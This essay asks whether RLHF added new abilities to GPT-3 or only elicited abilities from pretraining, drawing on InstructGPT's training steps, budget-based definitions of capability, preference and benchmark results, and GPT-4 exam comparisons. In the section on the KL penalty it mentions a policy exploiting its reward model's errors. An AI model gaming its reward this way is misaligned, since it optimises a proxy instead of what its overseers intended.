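# Did RLHF add capability to language models, or only elicit what pretraining had already taught them?

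## What is RLHF, and what would count as adding a capability?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of what it does. People mark which of the system's outputs they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and further training pushes the system towards outputs that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, a large language model that predicts text, into InstructGPT, which answers requests. In January 2022 it announced InstructGPT as the default model for its customers.

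GPT-3 often responded to a request with something other than an answer, and InstructGPT was much better at answering. One explanation is that RLHF taught the model to do something it could not do before. Another is that GPT-3 had already learned the ability from its training text, and RLHF made the model use it when asked. Observing the model after RLHF does little to show which is right, because both explanations predict that it will do things it did not do before. The evidence has to come from what people could have got the model to do before RLHF, so the answer depends largely on how hard they are allowed to try.

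OpenAI leaned towards the second explanation in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), its announcement of InstructGPT. Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike suggested there that the training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with clever prompting. They reasoned that the extra training had little room to teach anything new, because it used less than 2% of the computing power and data that had gone into GPT-3. This makes the claim plausible but doesn't establish it, because even a little data can teach a model something it couldn't have learned from general text, such as a password.

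### From a text predictor to an assistant

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in making a language model. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. The result is called a base model. All later training is called post-training, and RLHF is one kind.

A base model continues text, so whether it answers a question depends on where questions like it tend to appear. OpenAI's announcement used the request "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." The completion OpenAI printed from GPT-3 was a list of further requests to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 guesses at the pattern the words would belong to on a random web page. A page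 with that sentence on it may well be a list of exercises, where the next line is another exercise. The completion is therefore a good prediction, but it is almost no evidence of whether GPT-3 could have explained the moon landing.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps that produced InstructGPT. Suppose the moon-landing request is among the training prompts.

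In the first step, a person writes a good answer to a request. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to do this, and their demonstrations and the requests they answered formed a training set of about 13,000 prompts. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate the demonstrations, still by predicting the next token. This is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and a model trained this way will usually attempt an answer.

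In the second step the model writes several answers to the moon-landing request, between four and nine of them, and a contractor ranks them. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. From rankings on about 33,000 prompts OpenAI trained a reward model $r$, which takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number. For each pair in which the contractor preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the training lowers the quantity

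$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns log odds into a probability. The gap between two scores therefore stands for the log odds that a person would prefer the first answer to the second.

The third step is the reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This step ran on about 31,000 prompts without any human labels, so people influence it only through the reward model. The quantity to be maximised is, in its basic form, the average of

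$$r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the model that came out of the first step. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty because the reward model is only an approximation to human judgement, and a model that chases its score too far will exploit its errors. But the penalty also bears on the question of capability, since it ties the finished model to its starting point, and its ideal solution is a reweighted copy of that starting point.

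After this training, InstructGPT responds to the request with a sentence or so about people going to the moon, taking pictures and sending them back to Earth.

The three steps give the model different sorts of information. Demonstrations are written by other people and can contain things the model would never have produced, while rankings only sort the model's own outputs. If "RLHF" means the whole procedure, new abilities could enter by an obvious route, the contractors' own writing. If it means only the second and third steps, the route is narrower. People who argue about what RLHF did don't always say which they mean. The KL penalty measures distance from the model after SFT, so a small distance doesn't prove that the finished model is close to GPT-3.

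### A backflip learned from nothing

Before RLHF was applied to language models, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to simulated robots and Atari video games. The policy, the network that chooses each action, began with random parameters and had no pretraining. A person watched pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A reward model learned from these choices, with essentially the same loss as above. Meanwhile, the policy trained in the simulator to increase its predicted reward, producing new clips for the person to compare.

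A simulated robot called Hopper learned to do one backflip after another and land upright from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. On eight standard robotics tasks, 700 comparisons brought the policy close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. The method did less well on the Atari games, and it never learned to beat the first level of Q*bert from real human feedback.

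The training as a whole taught the backflip, since there was no earlier ability to elicit. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the policy did. Their choices set the goal, and the policy learned the movements by practice. RLHF can therefore add a capability. If it doesn't do so in language models, the reason must be how developers apply it there.

Results on one of the games, Enduro, suggest part of that explanation. The player must overtake other cars in a race, and a policy that moves at random hardly ever does, so reinforcement learning on the true score gets very little reward to learn from. Christiano and colleagues found that their human judges tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the policy trained on those judgments beat the same kind of policy trained on the score. Credit for partial progress led it to behaviour it probably wouldn't have found by chance.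 InstructGPT's reward model, by contrast, scored each response only once it was complete, and the KL penalty discouraged the policy from moving far from its starting model. That starting model had also been trained on a large part of the internet, which is why people dispute whether RLHF added capability to InstructGPT, though there is no such dispute about Hopper.

### Why "could produce it" needs a budget

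As a first attempt, we might say that training *elicits* a behaviour if the model could already produce it, and *adds* it if the model could not.

This is useless as it stands, because a language model can produce nearly any text. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, so nearly every sequence of tokens has a probability above zero. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and draws each token at random with equal probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, UNIFORM writes any particular twenty-token sentence about once in $10^{94}$ attempts. In this sense it could write a correct proof of any theorem that has one. If that were enough for having a capability, training could never add one to a language model. Much the same would be true of Hopper,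 whose random early movements could, with very small probability, have produced a backflip.

So "could" has to mean "could within some budget". Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's *accessible support* as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within finite budgets, including budgets for sampling, search and training. Post-training elicits behaviours when it makes those already in this set more likely, and creates, or adds, a capability when it enlarges the set.

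Li and Liu sort behaviours into four regimes. In one, the base model already produces the behaviour stably under ordinary sampling, and the demonstrations or preferences cover it well. They think that much instruction following, formatting and style can fall here, and that training only makes these behaviours more stable. In another, the behaviour sits in the tail of the distribution, so it rarely appears in a single attempt but does appear over many. Rewarding the rare successes can make them common. Test scores may then rise sharply, so Li and Liu warn that this regime is easily mistaken for the creation of a capability.

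The third regime covers behaviours behind a barrier, where success requires a series of unlikely intermediate steps. If a proof has ten steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten, it writes the whole proof about once in ten billion attempts, although it can do every step. If someone checks each step and keeps the correct ones, the model needs only about ten attempts per step, or about a hundred in all. The improvement comes from how the attempts are combined, which is why Li and Liu expect search, rewards for intermediate steps, tools and contact with an environment to overcome barriers, but not a reward on the finished answer alone. Enduro looks like a small example of this, though whether combining old skills in a new order makes a new skill is also disputed. In the fourth regime, neither the demonstrations nor the model's own attempts contain an example of the behaviour, so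 training cannot produce it without new information.

This is a position paper without experiments, and Li and Liu say themselves that accessible support has no unique estimator. Their definition of the fourth regime is also awkward, because it requires a probability of exactly zero, even though they point out that language models give non-zero probability to many sequences and that strict support is therefore too weak a notion. In practice, then, the fourth regime must depend on budgets like the others, and its border with the third will be blurred. But Li and Liu do ask the right question about any claim that RLHF added something, namely what the earlier model could do and with how many attempts.

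Researchers commonly measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a given problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$.

Take a problem that a model solved once in 50 attempts before training and 45 times in 50 afterwards. Put $p$ at 2% before and 90% after. With a budget of one attempt the model has gone from almost always failing to almost always succeeding, and it is natural to say that it has learned to solve the problem. With a budget of 50 the earlier model already had a 64% chance of at least one success, and with 200 it had 98%. On that budget the training elicited something the model could already do. (A single success in 50 is also thin evidence. It is compatible with a true rate of anything from about one in 2,000 to about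 one in ten.)

Suppose instead that the earlier model failed a problem in all of a million attempts, and the trained model solves it 45 times in 50. Training added a capability if we judge by any budget of up to a million attempts, but that might not hold for larger budgets. A million failures are consistent with a true success rate of one in ten million, and at that rate 100 million attempts would almost certainly produce a success. So the verdict depends on the budget even in this case, though hardly anyone would make that many attempts at a single problem.

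This makes the distinction relative to a purpose, not arbitrary. A customer who makes a request and reads one answer has a budget of one. Someone who wants to know whether a determined user could make a model dangerous should allow thousands of attempts. In reinforcement learning, the budget is the set of answers that the model samples during training, because a successful answer that is never sampled can't be rewarded. This budget shifts as training proceeds, since later samples come from a model that earlier rewards have already changed.

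Pass@k can also overstate a model's ability in two ways. First, it counts a success even if no one could have told the right answer from the wrong ones, which matters little for a sum that a program can check but a great deal for medical advice. Second, it counts lucky guesses. On a multiple-choice question with four options, blind guessing has a 94% chance of hitting the right one within ten attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) deals with lucky guesses by using two thresholds. A problem counts as impossible for the model if its chance of success is below a tiny probability $\epsilon$, and as reliably solvable if that chance is above a higher threshold $\delta$. The problems in between are the frontier of the model's learning. The one-in-50 problem would fall in between for any $\delta$ above 2%, and calling it either "already there" or "not yet there" would lose that information.

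It is harder to set a limit on training than on sampling. Experimenters often fine-tune the base model a little to see what it can do, but if they may use as much training as RLHF itself did, then by definition RLHF can never count as having added anything. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) avoids this by ruling out training of any kind. It counts a capability as latent if prompting or steering (intervening on the model's internal activity) brings it out, and as absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Harding and Sharadin are more lenient, and treat success after a very small fine-tuning run as indirect evidence that the ability was already there. Either choice is workable so long as the permitted training is much smaller than the training under examination, and some researchers have tried to measure the amount of permitted training in bits of information.

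### Abilities, attempts and neighbouring things

The budget sets how many attempts to allow, but we also need to decide what counts as an attempt, because a model may do something other than the task it was given. When asked to explain the moon landing, GPT-3 produced a list of exercises rather than a failed explanation.

Harding and Sharadin build their analysis on this difference. They adapt a long-standing philosophical idea that a person can do something if she would succeed if she tried. On their account, a model has a capability if there are some background conditions, such as a prompt and a sampling method, under which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. They describe such output as "trying", but make no claim about minds or wishes. The test is behavioural. If a model outputs 57 because it is adding 23 and 34, changing 23 to 24 should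 change the answer, but rewording the question should not. A model that outputs 57 because the prompt told it to fails this test, so its output doesn't count as addition. The test also helps identify prompts that appear to elicit an ability from a base model but actually supply the answer.

On this analysis, prompting with worked examples can get a model to try the right task, and RLHF mostly works in a similar way, by changing how often the model tries the task but not how often it succeeds when it tries. The analysis gives four reasons. RLHF involves few parameter updates compared with earlier training, the usual algorithms penalise large shifts, a little further fine-tuning undoes the effect, and suitable prompts bypass it.

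These reasons are not equally good for the present question. Harding and Sharadin's leading example is hate speech, which RLHF makes rarer without removing the ability to produce it. Because the effect is easy to undo or get around, we know the old ability survived, but the model could still have gained a new one, just as someone can learn Spanish without forgetting French. The other two reasons apply to gaining abilities as well as losing them, but they are about the size of the change, so they share the weakness of OpenAI's argument from the 2%.

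Harding and Sharadin's analysis is more useful for the problem that the model solved once in 50 attempts, where it can lead to a different conclusion from Li and Liu's. The conclusion depends on what happened in the other 49. If the model wrote more exercises instead of trying to solve the problem, then its one real attempt succeeded. That is weak evidence, but it points to an ability that training made easier to call up. If the model tried all 49 times and got the problem wrong, and no better prompt would have helped, then it did not reliably succeed when it tried. By Harding and Sharadin's standard it lacked the ability, and training that brings it to 45 in 50 has added it. Li and Liu would call the same change elicitation, since the correct answer was already within reach of 50 samples. Both descriptions fit what happened, but they differ over whether reliability is part of a capability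 or something additional.

For a question about where a model's competence came from, it seems better to report reliability separately and to use "elicit" in Li and Liu's sense: training elicits an ability when it makes reliable, or easy to call up, something the model could already show within a stated budget. Otherwise every improvement in consistency would count as a new capability, and the definition alone would settle the dispute over RLHF. "Elicit" then covers some very large changes, so the word should not suggest that they are trivial. A single result is also weak evidence in either direction. As *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out, one failed item may reflect an ambiguous question, an accident of sampling or a program that misread the answer.

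Knowledge is also separate from ability. Knowing that people have walked on the moon is different from being able to explain it so that a six-year-old can follow, and training could in principle supply either without the other. Style means length, tone and layout, all of which a model can change without changing any claim in its answer. A contractor who ranks two answers may be responding to any or all of these differences, and the reward model reduces the ranking to one number. So when people prefer the trained model's answer, we learn that they found something about it better, but we still have to find out what.

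A model can become more useful without becoming more capable. Suppose a customer asks for a calculation she can't check. A model that gets it right once in 50 tries is useless to her and may do harm, while one that gets it right 45 times in 50 might be worth paying for. Yet given a few hundred attempts, the first model might produce every answer that the second does.

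## What did the InstructGPT experiments show?

Ouyang and colleagues mostly measured which of two answers people preferred when each model had one attempt. Their results show that the trained models were much more useful, but only some of the results help explain why. To find out whether RLHF added capability to GPT-3, we would also want to know what GPT-3 could do with many prompts and attempts, which the study mostly didn't measure. Unlike many later comparisons, though, the study started all its models of a given size from the same pretrained GPT-3, so differences in pretraining can't explain the gap between the base model and the trained ones.

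### What people preferred

Ouyang and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The 40 or so contractors wrote most of the 13,000 demonstration prompts themselves. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the 33,000 comparison prompts and all of the 31,000 used for reinforcement learning. About 57% of the customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were for classification or question answering.

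Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Contractors compared each model's answers with those of the 175B SFT model. GPT-3 did worst, GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt (worked examples placed before the request) did better, the SFT models did better still, and the RLHF models did best. At 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answer to GPT-3's 85 ± 3% of the time, and to few-shot GPT-3's 71 ± 4% of the time. They preferred it to the SFT model's answer 73% of the time, which is the relevant figure if "RLHF" means only the reward model and the reinforcement learning. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

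The contractors also checked for invented content on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising an article, where the answer should use only information from the prompt. Across the three model sizes combined, GPT-3 invented something in 41% of its outputs and InstructGPT in 21%, an improvement in accuracy as well as manner. But GPT-3 already kept to the source in 59% of its outputs, and we don't know whether it failed on the same prompts every time. If its failures varied between attempts, a few more attempts would have produced an answer with no invented content for most prompts.

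Ouyang and colleagues generally told the contractors to skip evaluations for which they lacked the expertise. The comparisons therefore provide little evidence about difficult technical requests, where a gain in ability would be easiest to tell apart from a gain in presentation.

### Why people preferred a model 100 times smaller

The contractors even preferred the answers of the 1.3B InstructGPT to those of the 175B GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF did more to make the models helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size. That seems right for the requests of OpenAI's customers, but it doesn't mean the smaller model was as capable.

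The 1.3B InstructGPT was clearly less capable than the 175B GPT-3 on tests with fixed answers. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description, and random guessing scores 25%. With worked examples in the prompt, the 175B GPT-3 scored 79% and the 1.3B InstructGPT scored 56%. The 1.3B GPT-3 had scored 55% before any of this training. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, the large GPT-3 scored 70, the small InstructGPT 58 and the small GPT-3 59. RLHF left the small model about as good at these tasks as the GPT-3 of the same size.

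The preference result is still easy to understand. If someone asks for an explanation of the moon landing and the large model writes a list of further exercises, a short and fairly plain explanation from a much weaker model is the better answer, because the large model's extra knowledge doesn't help the user unless it appears in the answer.

### How much effort went into prompting GPT-3

The 71% figure needs particular care because it depends on how good the prompt was. Ouyang and colleagues put a prefix, a piece of text, before every request. Two of them, Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida, held a contest to find it. Each spent an hour with GPT-3 and submitted his two best prefixes. One of Almeida's won because it earned GPT-3's answers the highest score from the reward model.

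The comparison sets RLHF against a single prompt prefix, chosen from four candidates after two hours of work and used for every kind of request, from advertising copy to summaries. The prefix's results are therefore only a lower bound on what prompting could achieve, and other researchers later found better prompts for base models.

Even this prefix made a large difference. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time without the prefix and 71% of the time with it, which correspond to odds of 5.7 to 1 and 2.4 to 1. On the log-odds scale that the reward model uses, the prefix closed about half of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, though given the margins of error, the share could be anywhere from about a quarter to about two-thirds. The preferences also don't fit neatly on one scale, because InstructGPT beat the SFT model by at least as much as it beat the prompted GPT-3,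 yet the SFT model beat the prompted GPT-3 in a direct comparison.

Most of the test prompts came from customers who were already using earlier InstructGPT models and therefore wrote plain instructions. Ouyang and colleagues recognised that this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. One example is "Baby name ideas for a boy: 1. Alfred 2. Theo 3.", which leaves the model to continue the list. They left out the prefix this time, because these prompts already suited GPT-3. The results were much the same, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than before.

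This is probably the best evidence in the preference data that InstructGPT's lead came from more than recognising a request, but it isn't conclusive. The customers were not all skilled at writing prompts, and someone may prefer a list because it is tidier or stops in the right place.

In one published example, the form of the prompt led GPT-3 to attempt the task, so its answers can be compared with InstructGPT's. The prompt gives a news report on the death of Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and ends with three numbered questions. GPT-3 answered all three. It wrongly said that the chief justice announced her death, but copied her last statement word for word. InstructGPT correctly named the Supreme Court and loosely paraphrased the statement. A single example can't show how often either model reads a passage well.

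The tests with fixed answers allow a better check, because Ouyang and colleagues ran them both with and without worked examples. If RLHF only made existing abilities easier to elicit, InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3 should shrink when both models get examples. That happened on SST, which asks whether a snippet from a film review is positive or negative. There, 15 examples in the prompt raised GPT-3's accuracy at least as much as RLHF did. Without examples, the 1.3B GPT-3 classified 59% of the snippets correctly and the 1.3B InstructGPT 81%, but with examples both scored 84%. At 6B, GPT-3 scored 62% and InstructGPT 90% without examples, and 93% and 92% with them.

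RTE, which asks whether a conclusion follows from a passage, gave a different result. With examples in the prompt, the 175B InstructGPT scored 76.5% and the 175B GPT-3 only 61.4%. The gap is too large to be due to chance, even on a test with only 277 questions, but it may not all reflect a gain in ability. The 6B GPT-3 scored 68.2%, higher than the 175B GPT-3, which is nearly 30 times larger. The prompt seems to have suited the largest GPT-3 badly, and a better one might have removed much of InstructGPT's lead.

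### The argument from less than 2%

OpenAI argued that RLHF could teach GPT-3 little because it used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report that pretraining the 175B GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day at a million billion operations per second. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, about 0.13% as much as pretraining, and the reinforcement learning took 60, about 1.6%.

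These figures do support a comparison. It would be surprising if RLHF had taught GPT-3 as much as pretraining did, and OpenAI's own wording was that its ability to teach was limited "relative to what is learned during pretraining". But they don't show that RLHF taught nothing. A small fraction of GPT-3's pretraining is still a lot of computation. The cost of processing a token grows roughly in line with the number of parameters, so if the 1.3B GPT-3 read as much text as the 175B one, its entire pretraining took about 27 petaflop/s-days. The reinforcement learning on the large model used more than twice that, and no one would claim that the 1.3B model had learned nothing from its pretraining. (Much of the 60 didn't go on human feedback, however. Ouyang and colleagues mixed pretraining text into this stage, for reasons that have to do with the alignment tax, and this doubled the training time.)

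The amount of human input is a better guide. The demonstrations come to roughly 550,000 tokens, which is less text than *War and Peace*. The rankings contain far less information. Ranking nine answers means choosing one of 362,880 orders, which takes about 18.5 bits to record. Even if every ranking had covered nine answers, all 33,000 would fit into about 77 kilobytes, ignoring ties. The contractors can't have passed on much knowledge of history or French in so little data.

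But a model may learn things that aren't in the human feedback. Hopper, the simulated robot, learned its backflip from 900 comparisons, which contain at most 900 bits. It learned the movements by trying them in the simulator and observing their effects. InstructGPT had no equivalent of the simulator, so anything it learned by practice had to come through the reward model's scores.

That reward model had 6 billion parameters, whatever the size of the model being trained. It could provide a lot of information about what people like, but it is an unlikely source of facts or skills that the 175B model, almost 30 times larger, had not already learned. This seems a better argument for elicitation than the one from compute. The argument is weaker for the 1.3B model, because the reward model was more than four times larger and might have contained knowledge that the 1.3B model lacked, though the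 1.3B model's scores on HellaSwag and SQuAD hardly changed. The argument also doesn't rule out that reward strengthened combinations of skills that the 175B model almost never produced before.

The quantity of training data was a poor predictor of its effect. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175B GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN, a public collection of language tasks with instructions, and fine-tuned another copy on a similar collection called T0. On the customers' requests, both models did about as well as GPT-3 with the contest prefix, and worse than the SFT model with its 13,000 demonstrations. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to public collections favouring tasks that a program can mark, when the customers mostly wanted open-ended writing. We would expect a small,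 well-matched set of examples to beat a large, badly matched one if the training mainly pointed GPT-3 towards the right sort of response, but we might expect the same if it taught GPT-3 to write, so this result doesn't settle whether the training added capability.

### The alignment tax

RLHF also made the models worse at some tasks. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance a model loses on other tasks when it is trained to behave as people want. Ouyang and colleagues took this loss seriously partly because people may not adopt a technique that makes models worse at useful tasks.

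The losses appeared on reading comprehension (SQuAD, and DROP, whose questions often require counting or comparing), HellaSwag, and French-to-English translation. The table gives the 175B models' scores when the prompt included worked examples. The HellaSwag score is the percentage of correct answers, and the others measure overlap with reference answers or translations.

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text (InstructGPT) |
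|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The last column shows the results of their remedy, which was to keep training the model to predict text from GPT-3's pretraining data during the reinforcement learning, with eight pretraining examples for every response the model wrote. This eliminated the decline on SQuAD, reduced the declines on DROP and translation, and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. It had little effect on the contractors' preferences.

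A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. On the 1.3B model, Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty to 100 times its usual value and measured the distance from GPT-3 itself, but this did not recover the lost scores, and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because training calculates the penalty only on responses to customers' prompts, so a model can stay close to GPT-3 on those and still drift from it on translation.

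The alignment tax weakens the argument from the 2% compute figure, because training that can take 13 points off a translation score is large enough to change what a model does well. Damaging a skill is generally easier than building one, so the drop doesn't show that RLHF built any. But it does mean that no one can infer from the compute alone that RLHF left GPT-3's abilities as they were.

Some of the tax may be a problem of elicitation. Without worked examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP and InstructGPT scored 15.2, a much larger gap than the two points between them with examples. The SFT model scored 15.8 without examples and 35.9 with them, slightly above GPT-3's score with examples. Since a few examples restored nearly all of the lost score, these models could evidently still read the passages and find the answers, but without examples they probably phrased them differently. If the reference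 answer is "25 to 44", a full sentence containing those words will lose marks. The losses in the column for RLHF alone are harder to explain this way, because those models had examples to follow.

HellaSwag is the only test in the table where InstructGPT clearly beat GPT-3, but the gain can't be attributed to human feedback alone. RLHF by itself lowered the score, and the gain appeared only when OpenAI also trained on pretraining text. OpenAI would have needed to train a third model on the extra pretraining text without feedback to find out what the combination added.

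### Instructions in French and questions about code

More than 96% of the training data was in English, and very little of it involved code. Yet Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could answer questions about programs and sometimes followed instructions in other languages. They gave the 175B versions of GPT-3 and InstructGPT a French prompt asking for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. InstructGPT wrote the story in French, while GPT-3 produced more story-writing exercises in French. When asked about the purpose of a list in a short program, InstructGPT gave an explanation that was not quite correct, and GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the behavior but did not hand-pick the outputs, and they did not measure how often each model succeeded.

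People who think RLHF only elicits existing capability can fairly say that InstructGPT's French must have come from pretraining, because the model saw almost no French in its later training and GPT-3's own completion was in fluent French. Ouyang and colleagues also report that GPT-3 could do these tasks with more careful prompting. It answered the question about the program about half the time, so given two or three attempts it could already do what InstructGPT did.

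InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in French, although its later training included hardly any. Someone who thinks RLHF added a capability can argue that, wherever its French came from, the model must have learned something more general than a set of English responses, perhaps to treat an instruction as something to carry out. That is a fair point about what the model does by default, but GPT-3 could already carry out an instruction if the prompt made that the natural continuation. "Learned to follow instructions" therefore describes a change in when the model uses its abilities, which can be very general without adding a new ability.

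The generalisation was incomplete. When given a request in Swedish for the same story, InstructGPT wrote about a frog in ancient Greece, but mostly in English, and it twice called the frog "the groda", using the Swedish word. It could process enough Swedish to follow the prompt's subject, but the training had made it likely to respond in English as well as to respond with a story.

### Describing a task from examples

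The most striking claim that instruction training created a new ability came from outside OpenAI. In *Instruction Induction*, Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model could describe a task in words after seeing examples of it. They used 24 tasks, such as making a noun plural, translating a word or rewriting a sentence in formal language. The prompt described someone giving a friend an instruction and five inputs, and the friend writing an output for each. It then listed the five input-output pairs and ended with "The instruction was", which the model had to complete.

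Honovich and colleagues scored each instruction by giving it to a model with new inputs and counting how often the model produced the right output. Instructions written by people scored 66.4. Those written by the model that the researchers called InstructGPT scored 43.6 (65.7% of the human score), and those written by GPT-3 scored 6.5 (9.8%). Instructions from the smaller instruct models scored between 3.8 and 8.8, hardly better than those from base models of the same size. Honovich and colleagues concluded that the ability emerges only in a model that is both large enough and trained to follow instructions.

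If GPT-3 couldn't do this under any reasonable prompt, that would be good evidence for an added capability. But GPT-3's most common completions included "The friend's output was:" and "The friend wrote the following output:". These continue the story instead of describing the task, much as GPT-3 continued the list of exercises about the moon landing, so they hardly count as attempts in Harding and Sharadin's sense. Honovich and colleagues also took only the single most likely completion of one prompt. They didn't sample repeatedly or show GPT-3 a few solved puzzles first, which is the obvious way to get a base model to attempt an unfamiliar task. Their result shows a very large difference on a single attempt, but not what GPT-3 could have done with more attempts or with solved examples.

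The scoring also produced an odd result on the task of turning sentences into the passive, where GPT-3's irrelevant completions scored higher than the trained model's real descriptions. Given the GPT-3 completion "The friend wrote the following output:", the model that carried out the instructions often rephrased the input in the passive, which happened to be right. The trained model usually produced the instruction to reverse the subject and the object, which, taken literally, turns "The authors supported the scientist" into "The scientist supported the authors".

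### Which model was "InstructGPT"?

This result has a more serious problem as evidence about RLHF. The model that Honovich and colleagues called InstructGPT was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI offered through its API (the service through which customers use its models). OpenAI hadn't said how it made this model, and Honovich and colleagues explained that they were assuming it was one of the models Ouyang and colleagues had described. But OpenAI had already said, in a footnote to its January 2022 announcement, that the InstructGPT models in the API were updated versions trained with a slightly different method.

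OpenAI later disclosed more about the series. "Davinci" was its name for its largest models.

| Model | Starting point | Training after that |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | the original 175B GPT-3 | none |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | imitation of demonstrations and of top-rated model outputs |
| code-davinci-002 | a newer base model, trained on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021 | none |
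| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | imitation of demonstrations and of top-rated model outputs |
| text-davinci-003 | builds on text-davinci-002 | reinforcement learning (PPO) against a reward model |

OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 without reinforcement learning. It used supervised fine-tuning to make the model imitate model outputs that contractors had rated 7 out of 7. Human ratings therefore influenced the model through the selection of training examples, with no reward model to maximise. text-davinci-002 also started from a different base model, which had been trained on newer text and a lot of code.

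Honovich and colleagues were therefore comparing two models, davinci and text-davinci-002, that differed in both pretraining and later training. Either difference might explain why only one of them could describe tasks. The smaller instruct models did poorly, but that doesn't help to separate the two explanations. They were older 001 versions that were not built on the new base model, so text-davinci-002 was both the only large instruct model in the test and the only one with the newer pretraining. Testing code-davinci-002 would have helped, especially with a few solved puzzles in its prompt. If it had succeeded, the ability would have been there before any training on instructions.

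The same confusion affects any study from this period that compares "GPT-3" with "InstructGPT" through the API. In a December 2022 essay, Yao Fu tried to trace ChatGPT's abilities to their sources, separating the contributions of training on code, instruction tuning and RLHF. He described all three as having unlocked abilities whose foundations lay in the original GPT-3. "Unlocked" suits some of these changes better than others, since a model trained further on a large amount of code could easily learn something that GPT-3 had not learned.

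Outsiders could not tell whether an improvement from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 came from reinforcement learning or from better data. Both models belong to the same newer family and only text-davinci-003 was trained with PPO, which makes comparing them look like a much better test of reinforcement learning. But OpenAI warned that it generally used the best data available when it trained each model, so even models trained by the same method might have learned from different data.

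## Which abilities rose after RLHF, and which fell?

People who compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT through OpenAI's API often couldn't separate the effects of RLHF from those of newer pretraining. A developer can avoid this problem by giving a model the same test before and after RLHF. If the test has right answers, the scores also don't depend on which answers people prefer.

### The same exams before and after

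OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's base model with the model after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. These included the LSAT for law schools, American Advanced Placement (AP) exams, a set of medical questions and three levels of a sommelier's theory exam. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability at exams came mostly from pretraining.

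The prompts make this better evidence than most comparisons with a base model. They contained solved questions in the same format, each with an explanation, and the model wrote its own explanation before choosing a letter. The base model therefore had little opportunity to do something other than the task, the behavior that had made GPT-3 look so weak.

Scores on some exams changed much more than the average. The RLHF model did better on 13 exams and worse on 15. Scores rose from 58% to 72% on AP Chemistry and fell from 90% to 77% on AP Microeconomics. But changes of this size could easily be due to chance, because most of the exams were short. The microeconomics exam had only 30 questions, so the drop amounts to four of them, and 24 of the 28 exams had 100 questions or fewer. The comparison makes a large general gain or loss at exam questions very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out smaller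 changes in particular subjects.

OpenAI didn't compare the two models on questions that needed a written answer because, it said, its way of sampling those answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions. That reason is fair, but the comparison therefore leaves out the tasks on which RLHF might have helped most.

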